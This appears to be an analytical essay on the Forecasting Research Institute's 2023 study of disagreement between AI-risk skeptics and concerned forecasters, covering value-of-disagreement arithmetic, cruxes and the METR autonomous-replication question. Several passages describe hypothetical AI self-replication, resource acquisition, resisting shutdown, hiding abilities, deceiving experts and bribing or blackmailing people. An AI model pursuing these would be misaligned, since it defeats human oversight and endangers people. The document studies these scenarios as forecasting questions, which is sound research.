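In words, this is what Alice would gain by switching to Bob's forecast if Bob is right, plus what Bob would gain by switching to Alice's if Alice is right. VOD is the disagreement now, minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D now − (w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no)

A positive VOD means a convergent crux, which should bring the two people closer together. A negative VOD means a divergent one.

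The weight w is an average of the two people's probabilities of a yes. FRI converts each probability into odds, multiplies the two odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability.

FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, and usually reported the median pair. On one of the in-depth questions, the median pair by percent of maximum was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake gave this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%.

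| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement on FRI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake's odds of a yes are about 0.176 and Yael's are about 0.460. The square root of their product gives odds of 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. Weighting the last two rows by 22.2% and 77.8% gives an expected disagreement of 0.466. The VOD is therefore about 0.026, or 5.35% of their current disagreement. A perfect convergent crux would remove 100%, and the question about transformative growth in the first section's imaginary case of Alice and Bob removes 99.3%.

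Rosenberg and colleagues also report this result as a fall in the expected gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or about 1.2 points. The Forecasting Research Institute repeats the 1.2-point figure in its summary. But the 21.48 comes from taking 5.35% off 22.7, and the 5.35% was calculated on the logarithmic scale. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a fall of about 1.0 point, or 4.6%. The difference is small and doesn't affect the conclusion that this question would settle little of the disagreement.

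The choice of w matters more. The gap should shrink by about 1.8 points if Blake's 15% is the right chance of a yes, but not at all if Yael's 31.5% is right. Yael's forecast would fall after a no and rise after a yes. Because Yael is coherent, these changes balance under Yael's own probabilities, so Yael can't expect to move towards Blake on average. Blake expects the gap to shrink because Blake thinks a no is more likely than Yael does.

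A question can have positive VOD only for people who disagree about how likely a yes is. If two coherent people give a yes the same probability, they weight the two answers in the same way, and each expects to end up, on average, where they started. Their disagreement can't be expected to shrink, so their VOD is zero or negative on FRI's scale. A convergent crux needs positive VOD, so it is always something the two people could bet on, which isn't true of every question with high VOI.

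Alice and Bob are 39 points apart, but one question would settle nearly all of their disagreement because they have very different expectations about growth. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no single question is likely to reduce a large disagreement much, because if such a question existed, people would already disagree less. Alice and Bob's case shows that this doesn't follow, but the suggestion is right about people who expect much the same things in the next few years, as the two sides in the 2022 tournament often did.

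### How far a skeptic can expect to move

The skeptics' raw VOI scores were tiny, which might suggest that they had refused to name anything that would change their minds. Some of this is just arithmetic. The first section's limit for a skeptic at 0.1%, a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, is one case of a general rule. If a forecaster is at p today and gives a chance q to later reaching r or higher, then

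q ≤ p / r

Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 0.5% chance of later moving to 20%, the median final forecast among concerned participants. The chance is that high only if their forecast would drop to zero in every other case.

The realistic limit is usually much lower, since few skeptics would drop to zero just because nothing alarming had happened by 2030. If the forecast would never fall below some level s, the limit becomes

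q ≤ (p − s) / (r − s)

A skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and would lower it to 0.09% after a few uneventful years, can give only about a 1.1% chance of raising it to 1%. The median skeptic's answers to the METR question were close to this, with a 1% chance that it would resolve yes and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it did.

Concerned participants can expect much larger changes in their forecasts. Someone at 25% could coherently give up to a 76% chance that their forecast will fall to 2%, although at that maximum they would have to expect to become certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases. A skeptic at 0.1% can't expect to move by more than 0.2 percentage points on average, in either direction. So if the two groups expect to converge in percentage points, nearly all of the movement has to come from the concerned participants. A skeptic who is wrong about AI may still have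 to raise their forecast a hundredfold, because the limit applies only to the average change they can expect.

One skeptic, who had started at 0.000001%, suggested on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. In the participant's words, "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The participant multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again.

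A skeptic's VOI can also be low because they think a yes is very unlikely, even if it would alarm them. To separate how likely the skeptics thought a yes was from how much it would change their minds, Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' scores using the concerned group's probabilities for each question. The new scores show how much the concerned group should expect the skeptics to learn. On the METR question, the skeptics' median score rose about 120-fold and the question went from eighth place to second, because a yes would change the skeptics' minds but they didn't expect one.

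### How far to trust the scores

Each group had eleven people, so a median was one person's answer, and a different eleven might have ranked the questions differently. FRI tested this with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the existing participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculating each question's median VOI.

For the concerned group, the growth question ranked above almost every other question in every sample, and the second-ranked question did nearly as well. Most of the order below those two could be due to chance. For the skeptics, the top question ranked above each of the others in only about 75% of samples. I would therefore take the first few places seriously and ignore small differences in rank below them.

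The bootstrap resamples only FRI's participants. FRI picked them for their views and their willingness to collaborate, so the bootstrap can't show what skeptics or concerned experts in general would say.

The skeptics' ranking also depends on which measure you use. The METR question ranked eighth by median VOI but second by median percent of maximum. The two medians can come from different skeptics, and their forecasts of catastrophe were so far apart that this makes a large difference. For 18 of the 37 questions, the skeptics' median VOI was zero or so small that it was probably computer rounding error, so their order is meaningless.

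FRI also checked whether people's answers were logically possible. It collected 647 sets of forecasts, about four-fifths of the 814 it would have had if all 22 participants had answered all 37 questions. In six sets, P(C) × P(U given C) was greater than P(U) and the participant didn't fix the problem when asked, so FRI dropped them. It dropped seven more that implied catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the answer was no, which it assumed was a mistake. These 13 sets were 2% of the total, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is what you would expect from competent people making a few honest errors.

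I find the 2% less reassuring because the check is strict for skeptics and very lenient for everyone else. Suppose two people give an event a 20% chance. The one who starts with a risk of 0.1% can't put the risk above 0.5% if it happens, while the one who starts at 25% can give any figure from 0% to 100% and still pass. Also, four of the thirteen dropped sets were for the question that ranked first for the skeptics.

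A better test is whether people gave similar answers when they had more time. FRI asked about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI-caused disasters of increasing size by 2030, in both a ten-minute and a one-hour version. In the short version, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened, above the group's starting forecast of 25%. In the long version, the median was 17%, below the starting forecast. Individual answers to the long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

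Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the conditional forecasts aren't robust. Some of the change may have come from clarifications that FRI added to the long version during May. Under one of these, a terrorist attack with a much deadlier bioweapon would count if the attacker couldn't have built the weapon without advanced AI. Such an attack is weaker evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control. Most of the 37 questions were never re-examined at greater length.

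The scores also depend on which of the two readings of a conditional forecast each participant used. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20% and the chance of new AI regulation at 35%. They think regulation would cut the risk to 15% with all else equal, but they would put the risk at 25%, all things considered, in a world where regulation had passed.

The averaging rule works only with the 25% answer, which gives a risk of 17.3% without regulation. If the participant answers 15% instead, FRI will infer 22.7% and record regulation as good news, when the participant would take it as bad news. Even if only a few participants answered this way, they could appear to disagree with people who shared their view of the world.

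Participants may also have imagined different events. If you ask whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless case that only technically meets the conditions. They will give very different conditional forecasts, although they might react the same way to the same event.

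There is already some evidence that people don't change their forecasts as they say they will. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but during the same two months several of them lowered them substantially because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI risk.

FRI never asked about combinations of indicators, so nobody can add up the scores. Ten questions that would each remove 5% of a disagreement might together remove half of it, or little more than 5% if they all track the same underlying development. They could also remove more than half, if two results that mean little separately would be alarming together. *The promise of conditional forecasting* points out that the overlap can differ from person to person. Someone who thinks in terms of general institutional competence may see two questions about how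 governments handle different crises as almost the same question, while others may see them as entirely separate. By 2030 participants will learn the answers to more than thirty of these questions, and the 2023 forecasts don't show how they expected those answers, taken together, to change their views.

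## The indicators each side named in 2023

The skeptics and the concerned group mostly wanted to find out different things by 2030. When Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by median value of information (VOI), the two groups' top fives did not overlap. The skeptics' top five were mainly about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power, while the concerned group's were mainly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Each group's top question was whether people who currently agree with that group would change their minds.

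### What the skeptics most wanted to know

These are the median forecasts for the skeptics' top five questions. "Risk" means the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| By 2030 | Skeptics' chance of a yes | Skeptics' risk if yes | Skeptics' risk if no | Concerned group's chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 30% |
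| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause human extinction | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 40% |
| An AI swings a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 2% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 30% |
| An intergovernmental AI safety body exists | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% |

The figures in a row can come from different people, so they don't have to satisfy the averaging rule. For example, one person would be inconsistent if they started at 0.1% and moved up to 0.75% after a yes on lethal technology but also up to 0.19% after a no.

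To settle the top question, FRI would ask the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament again in 2030. Their median forecast of extinction was 0.38%, so it would have to rise about thirteenfold to reach 5%. Even then, the median skeptic would raise their own forecast only to 1%. The concerned group's probability that the superforecasters would reach 5% was six times the skeptics' probability.

The lethal technology question also depends on superforecasters, and resolves yes only if the 20 most accurate of them give a median chance of at least 90% that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The question matters to the skeptics because many of them based their low forecasts on how hard it is to kill everyone. Gus, for example, thought that an all-out nuclear war with today's weapons would probably kill 60% of people but not 99.99%. The median concerned participant's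 forecast would stay at 25% either way.

The election question counts as a yes only if someone finds that an AI "autonomously and intentionally" changed or heavily influenced the result. A campaign that used AI to produce propaganda wouldn't count, because people would be directing it. Rosenberg and colleagues also give slightly different medians for this question elsewhere, with a 0.4% chance of a yes and a 1.5% risk if it happens. On either set of figures, it is among the events that the skeptics least expect and that would alarm them most.

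The shutdown question covers a much wider range of events. Developers would have to try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million to develop, after it had sought power at least once. FRI's list of qualifying behaviour includes:

- acquiring a large amount of computing power
- taking control of a bank account
- manipulating people into acting for it
- interfering with weapons
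- hacking
- getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it

The system has to do one of these things autonomously, but it doesn't have to succeed at anything dangerous. This may be why the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise only to 0.20% if the answer were yes.

The intergovernmental body would need a budget of at least $20 million, the US and China as members, and a mission to promote AI standards and check that members follow them. Leaders of alignment organisations would also have to agree that the people running it understood existential risk. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk differs by 0.02 percentage points depending on whether such a body exists, so the question ranks fifth on this list while providing very little information.

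### What the concerned group most wanted to know

The concerned group's answers moved much further. Its top five questions exclude the one about explosive economic growth, which was worth more to the group than any of these but doesn't resolve until 2070.

| By 2030 | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Concerned group's risk if yes | Concerned group's risk if no | Skeptics' chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
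| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (one-hour version) | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% |
| The same finding by METR (ten-minute version) | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% |

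The five researchers are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. At least three of them would have to say that their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI had halved.

The war question would resolve "yes" only if at least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia officially declared war on each other and the war lasted at least a year. A "no" would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a huge undeclared war wouldn't count.

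The alignment question requires only a solution in principle, one that "most people who thought about this carefully agree should work". Both groups gave this a 5% chance. Such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median skeptic's unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as typical of the concerned group's greater trust in theoretical arguments. They also point out that the concerned group would choose the panel that decides whether the solution qualifies, so some participants may have been forecasting how well the panel's opinion would match the real danger.

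Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the two lists that studying what one group is unsure about would do little to persuade the other. That seems right for the questions about war and a theory of alignment, but too strong for the METR question, which ranked second for the skeptics by percentage of the maximum.

### The METR question

Barnes wrote in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* that in 2023 METR was working with AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to test their models. It focused on whether a model could gain resources on its own and evade human oversight. Its staff didn't think the models of the time posed very large risks, but thought this could change quickly.

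For a yes by the end of 2030, METR or a project with similar goals has to conclude that state-of-the-art models can do three things:

- devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, meaning detailed plans they could carry out to copy themselves without direct human help
- acquire the physical, digital or other resources they need to run and replicate
- resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment

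The models have to show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. The evaluators apply their own standard of what counts as effective. If findings from several projects conflict, a panel of experts determines the majority view, and researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group decide which projects count. The evidence can come from published research, official reports or reliable news sources.

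All 22 participants answered the one-hour version. The median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Skeptics' answers ranged from 0.0001% to 25% and the concerned group's from 3% to 60%, so the groups overlapped, but eight of the eleven skeptics answered 4% or lower.

The METR question was the strongest convergent crux in the project. For each of the 121 cross-group pairs, FRI identified the question resolving by 2030 that would most reduce the pair's disagreement. The METR question came first for 49 pairs, 33 with the long version and 16 with the short one. The next best question, about AI writing and deploying better AI without permission, came first for seven. Having two versions gave the METR question an advantage, but the long version alone still came first for far more pairs than the next best question. Most pairs, 72 of the 121,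 had a different top crux, and these were spread over 21 questions.

For a few pairs, the answer would remove much more of the disagreement than the 5% FRI reports for the median pair. Flint, a skeptic who put the risk at 1.1%, thought a yes had a 1% chance, while Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, thought the chance was 55%. Riley would go up to 35% after a yes and down to 23.9% after a no. FRI calculated that the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement. For many other pairs it would make no difference, and for some it would widen the disagreement.

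### Why a "no" would do most of the work

The METR question would narrow the disagreement mostly by making the concerned group a little less worried, while the skeptics' views stayed the same.

The forecasts of Blake and Yael, from the last section's example, would move closer together only if the answer is no, which both of them expect. The group medians follow a similar pattern. A no would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 22.8%, because AI would have improved for years without anyone finding these abilities. A yes would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, but someone who gives that answer a 1% chance can't expect it to close much of the gap.

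A no is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the question also resolves no if evaluators never run a demanding enough test. Ume, a concerned participant, gave a yes only a 6% chance, partly because Ume doubted that people would think it wise to test such abilities in a sufficiently open environment. Without such a test, a no would give the concerned group little reason to feel calmer in 2030.

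### What a "yes" would mean to different people

Rosenberg and colleagues say that nearly everyone agreed a yes would be bad news. That is true of the skeptics, since nine would become more worried and two wouldn't change their forecasts. But in the concerned group, eight would become more worried and three less worried. That group's median forecast after a yes would be 25%, the same as its starting forecast, even though individual forecasts would change a lot in both directions.

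Ume's estimate would fall from 60% to 3%, the largest change of all. Ume thought an AI that could do all this and let people see it would probably be aligned and showing what it could do when asked. Ume thought it much less likely that a hostile system would be good enough to pass the test, too weak to take over, and foolish enough to reveal itself. If the answer were no, Ume's estimate would rise to about 64% by the averaging rule.

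Zoe would become less worried if evaluators revealed this behaviour by 2030, because that would show they were doing their job well. For Riley, a yes would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer. Riley wasn't sure which effect would be larger, though the forecast of 35% implies that it would be the second.

Two skeptics would raise their forecasts to 5%, Gus from 0.5% and Kim from 0.02%. Gus thought a convincing yes would show that people were building systems that were hard to control and on the way to acting independently. Kim worried about an "AGI virus" that could work in secret, and thought that even if most advanced AI was safe, a single mistake or one malicious person might release it. Both thought the event was unlikely, with Gus giving it a 3.5% chance and Kim 0.1%.

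James, another skeptic, thought a yes would be less frightening than it sounded. The models might barely pass. They would need only the ability to do these things, and nobody would have to be harmed. People would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

The skeptics who thought a yes most likely tended to think it could happen without much danger. Blake, who gave it 15%, took the question to be whether evaluators could pressure a model into behaviour they considered worrying. Blake would have gone "far, far lower" if it had been about models doing these things unprompted in the real world. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically passed. For skeptics like these, a yes would partly be evidence about the evaluators, so it isn't surprising that Blake's view would barely change.

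### What readers found wrong with the wording

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was pleased that one question might settle a significant part of the disagreement, but was unsure what the condition about avoiding shutdown meant. It might mean that an AI could keep copies of itself with several cloud computing companies, pay for them in different ways, and replace any that were shut down, or that it could break into secure private computing clusters and run across them. The commenter thought the second would be much harder than the other conditions, because the most advanced models need specialised hardware and a human attempt would take a team of engineers.

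Participants faced the same ambiguity. Zoe gave one of the lowest forecasts in the concerned group because copies running on cloud services leave logs that people can trace. Zoe thought an AI would probably have to hack into other hardware, which is close to the harder version. Someone with the easier version in mind could think a yes much more likely and find it much less alarming.

The wording also sets different standards for different abilities. A model only has to produce workable plans for copying itself, but it has to be able to resist shutdown successfully. Evaluators might confirm the planning and the acquisition of resources years before anyone agrees on whether a model can resist shutdown. The question would stay unresolved until then, even though most of what Gus and Kim feared might already have happened.

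### Why each side would follow its own peers

The question about the five alignment researchers was the strongest divergent crux. In the median pair, Riley started at 30% and Claire, a skeptic, at 0.0000001%. Riley put the chance of a yes at 20%, and would lower the forecast to 15% if it happened and raise it to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire put the chance at 1% and wouldn't change her forecast either way. FRI calculated that the answer should increase their disagreement by about 10%.

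The possibility of good news about AI could be expected to drive the two groups apart because the concerned group thinks the news is more likely than the skeptics do. If the skeptics are right about the chances, the concerned group will very likely be disappointed and become more worried. On the METR question, the skeptics expect the reassuring answer, so they expect the concerned group to feel relieved.

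This explains much of FRI's ranking. A six-month pause in AI research, a collapse in AI investment and an intergovernmental safety body would also each reassure the concerned group, which thought all three more likely than the skeptics did. All three were divergent cruxes. By contrast, the second-ranked convergent crux by raw score was a hundredfold drop, within one month, in the computing power needed for the best performance on a leading AI test. Both groups saw this as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The concerned group gave it a 15% chance and the skeptics 2%, so again the skeptics were more confident of the reassuring answer.

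Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their forecasts. Gus said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and it would depend on why they had changed their minds. The concerned group was more open to the other side's authorities. For the median concerned participant, learning whether superforecasters had become worried was worth 0.43% of the maximum, but learning whether alignment researchers had become less worried was worth 2.43%.

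Rosenberg and colleagues don't think participants simply planned to copy their friends. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too, whereas someone whose reasoning you think is flawed may change their mind for another bad reason. But one skeptic did defer to others during the project, doubling a forecast because most other people's were higher and citing "wisdom of the crowds".

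One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that several concerned participants had short-run forecasting records at least as good as the superforecasters'. That weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters, but it gives the skeptics no reason to defer to alignment researchers, who have no record of forecasting extinction either.

Questions about other people's opinions also have a weakness as tests, which is that they suggest something persuasive may turn up by 2030 without specifying what. If three of the five researchers halve their estimates, Gus will want to hear their reasons, and those reasons will be the real crux. The skeptics' top two questions have this problem, as do the concerned group's questions about researchers and a theoretical solution. I think the METR question is better because it describes something an AI would have to do, though evaluators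 still have to judge whether the AI has done it.

### The growth question divided the concerned group itself

FRI defined transformative growth as a year by 2070 in which the world's real economic output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The concerned group's median forecast of this happening was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the skeptics was 11.2%, so the two groups' forecasts didn't overlap.

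The participants disagreed about whether transformative growth would be bad news, unlike Alice and Bob in the first section's imaginary case, who agreed it would be terrible. Across both groups, ten people thought it would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Within the concerned group, six would be less worried if it happened and five would be more worried.

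After a year of 15% growth, Vincent would go up from 30% to 60%, and Stella would go down from about 10% to 1%. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI that could destroy the world probably had a lot in common. Stella had noticed that FRI's definition of growth excluded anything produced by AI that humans don't control, so such a year would mean that people had built enormously powerful systems and kept them under control. A catastrophe would then require a later system to escape the methods that had worked on the earlier ones.

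For most of the concerned group, then, transformative growth was good news that the skeptics didn't expect. The question of whether it would happen was the most informative one for the concerned group, but it was also one of the strongest divergent cruxes. People who argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth may want to settle first what they would conclude if it did.

### Red flags and green flags

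Rosenberg and colleagues looked for indicators, including unlikely ones, that would make people much more worried (red flags) or much less worried (green flags).

The skeptics' main red flags were an AI swinging an election, a "yes" answer to the METR question, and a series of increasingly destructive AI disasters. Each would raise the median skeptic's forecast about tenfold, to at least 1%. Each would also mean that AI was both more dangerous and less well controlled than they had expected.

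The skeptics' green flags were much weaker. If annual corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, the median skeptic's estimate would drop from 0.1% to 0.05%. If countries enforced a pause in AI research for at least six months, it would drop to 0.09%. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a slowdown would mainly make them more confident that this wouldn't happen before 2100.

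War between major powers was the concerned group's clearest red flag, at 40%. Its green flags were more numerous and far more powerful. They included a solution to alignment (2%), alignment researchers changing their minds (6%), a six-month pause (9%) and the same fall in investment (10%). The group gave the pause only a 5% chance of happening and the fall in investment 12%.

One green flag was a language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed into it, and still performed well at other tasks. The median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 8% if someone built one. FRI also required "robust theoretical reasoning" to show that the model would never describe violence, and Ume thought this would take a very advanced understanding of how language models work. Participants who gave low forecasts were reacting to that understanding, which would be useful for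 much more than preventing violent language.

### How an hour's thought turned a red flag green

The "escalating warning shots" question requires an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days. Another must follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Damage alone would be enough both times, although Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the question as AI killing large and increasing numbers of people. For each disaster, more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to believe that it wouldn't have reached these levels without advances in AI since 2022.

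The concerned group's figure fell from 37% in the ten-minute version to 17% in the one-hour version, which changed the indicator from one of their biggest red flags to a green flag. The skeptics' figure rose from 0.32% to 1.3%, which made the indicator their largest red flag.

A warning shot can be reassuring if you think people will heed it. James, the skeptic who doubted that the METR question was so alarming, compared humanity to an immune system that responds when an AI does something bad. Some concerned participants reasoned similarly about evaluations. If your worst fear is a system that hides its abilities until it is too late to stop it, you may prefer to see the danger early. Zoe's estimate would fall from 21% to 18% if a leading model proved able to deceive human experts over a sustained period.

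The reversal may also be partly due to chance, because so few people answered. Six of the eight concerned participants who answered the short version would have become more worried. The seven who answered the long version split four to three in favour of becoming less worried, so one different answer could have changed the majority.

The two versions of a question about US policy gave equally unstable results. In the short version, FRI asked whether at least four of 12 policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser had published through Open Philanthropy would be in force by 2030. The median concerned participant said 65% and the median skeptic 15%. In the long version, FRI raised the number to five and required the federal government to have formally implemented them. These stricter conditions should have lowered both medians, but only the concerned group's fell, to 36%, while the skeptics' rose to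 50%. This reversal on a question about ordinary politics is a reason to be wary of both groups' ten-minute answers about less familiar subjects.

### Questions that mattered to neither side

For six of the questions, at least half of those who answered in each group expected to learn nothing about the risk from the result.

| By 2030 | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Skeptics' chance of a yes |
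|---|---|---|
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| AI alone writes five academic review articles in journals of at least average standing and five top-ten iPhone apps | 20% | 5% |
| One US party's voters are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
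| Four peer-reviewed examples show AI models pursuing instrumentally convergent goals | 65% | 14% |
| At least 40% of experts from four other fields agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek self-preservation and resources | 50% | 30% |

FRI had expected some of these to matter more, especially economic growth. But many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe and didn't find 4% growth very surprising. One pointed out that the US economy had grown faster than that during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Others thought the result could be interpreted either way, since large gains from AI might mean people had learned to control it or that it was becoming more powerful.

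The experts in the last row would be evolutionary biologists, complex systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists. Their agreement would support instrumental convergence in theory, but the skeptics wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously. Ume thought the peer-reviewed examples wouldn't mean very much, because researchers could produce them without much difficulty.

Several other questions about future AI capabilities had no value for the median skeptic and less than 0.5% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant.

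| By 2030 | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Skeptics' chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| An AI reliably writes bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% |
| An AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions | 33% | 19% |
| A robot controlled by AI assembles a complicated model car from ordinary instructions | 20% | 5% |
| An AI finds the key steps in solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% |

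The skeptics thought the coding and mathematics results were more likely than the concerned group did, so they weren't assuming AI would stay weak for the rest of the decade. They could imagine an AI solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2030 and still think AI had almost no chance of causing human extinction by 2100.

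## What the short-term indicators left unexplained

The METR question was the best convergent crux in the project, but for the median pair it would remove only 5.35% of the disagreement, or 5.69% in its ten-minute version. The next best question, about a robot assembling a model car, would remove 2.81%. Rosenberg and colleagues say that any one indicator could explain roughly 5 to 10% of the disagreement, though the upper end of that range seems to come from their value of information figures for individuals rather than pairs. By either measure, at least nine-tenths of the typical disagreement would remain after any single question was answered.

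The researchers attribute much of the remaining disagreement to different expectations about the long run: when AI will far surpass humans, whether it will have goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. They also think skeptics and concerned experts trust different kinds of evidence.

### Powerful AI this century, dominant AI in 2045 or 2450

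At a participant's suggestion, FRI surveyed both groups about the longer term. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

They disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and be at least as dominant over us as we were over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said "never". (Some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.)

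The skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. They thought the last few percent of tasks might include very important ones, and cited the slow progress of self-driving cars. An AI would also need physical abilities to gain power over resources, and they expected physical abilities to take longer to develop than cognitive ones. Two skeptics thought there was a limit to how much AI could learn from text, and would revise their views if it could learn from sensory data as people do. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

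Concerned participants thought human-level AI would speed up AI research, so the next advance would come quickly. One of them, Quentin, doubted that an AI would need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it or do much of the work through computer systems.

Someone who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 has little reason to treat 2030 as a decisive year. An alarming result would have to bring their 2450 date forward by centuries to change their forecast for 2100 much.

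### Severe harm over a thousand years

FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included human extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and median well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale of how people rate their lives. (The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.) AI could cause these outcomes by itself or through human misuse.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
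|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row gives the totals that Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise, a 40% chance of severe harm according to the concerned group and 30% according to the skeptics. These totals are rough. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40% rather than 30%, because each median can come from a different person.

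Broadening the outcomes and extending the time period both brought the groups closer together, but in different ways. With the broader outcomes and the same 2100 deadline, the concerned group's forecast was less than five times the skeptics', compared with well over a hundred times for existential catastrophe. But the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to about 27. It shrank to 10 points only when FRI extended the period to a thousand years.

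Agreement on the total also isn't agreement about extinction, as the forecasts for each outcome by 2100 make clear.

| By 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly through human misuse | 2% | 4% |
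| Very low well-being, mainly through AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |

Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's column total and less than 1% of the skeptics'. Sums of medians are imprecise, but the contrast is too large for that to matter. The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about a world where people survive but are miserable.

For the years after 2100, FRI asked only for a combined figure for extinction and other bad outcomes, so extinction might account for much of the skeptics' 30% or very little of it. Someone who fears a surveillance state in 2600 could give the same thousand-year forecast as someone who fears that AI will kill everyone by 2060, even though people might eventually overthrow the surveillance state.

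The skeptics expected AI to change the world less by 2100, for better as well as for worse. The concerned group gave a 38% chance to the best outcome, in which people have deployed powerful AI by then and median well-being is above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave it 13.5%. The skeptics gave a higher chance to powerful AI with well-being between 4 and 8, at 25.5% compared with the concerned group's 10%.

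### Why an AI would kill everyone, and whether it could

Both groups thought an AI could have dangerous goals, but they disagreed about how common such goals would be. Gus, a skeptic, imagined objectives ranging from benevolence to hatred and put the chance that an AI would seek human extinction at 15%. Blake, another skeptic, asked who would go to the trouble of hunting down every cockroach on Earth. Dean thought deception would use up some of an AI's resources, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one and people would catch it. One skeptic expected AI to learn human values from training on human data.

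The concerned participants replied that an AI could harm people without hating them. It might use up the resources people need to live, or remove them because they could interfere with its plans. Stella thought limits on an AI's goals would be hard to specify, and that someone would eventually build a powerful system without them. A safer system might be too limited to stop it. Stella also doubted that training on human data would produce human values. A model can copy what people do without copying the thinking behind it, and may then behave very differently in a new situation.

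The skeptics often doubted that an AI could kill everyone because some people live in remote places. Claire pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live mostly by subsistence farming. Pascal, on the concerned side, thought that before attacking, an AI could win public support for changes that would leave few people living out of reach.

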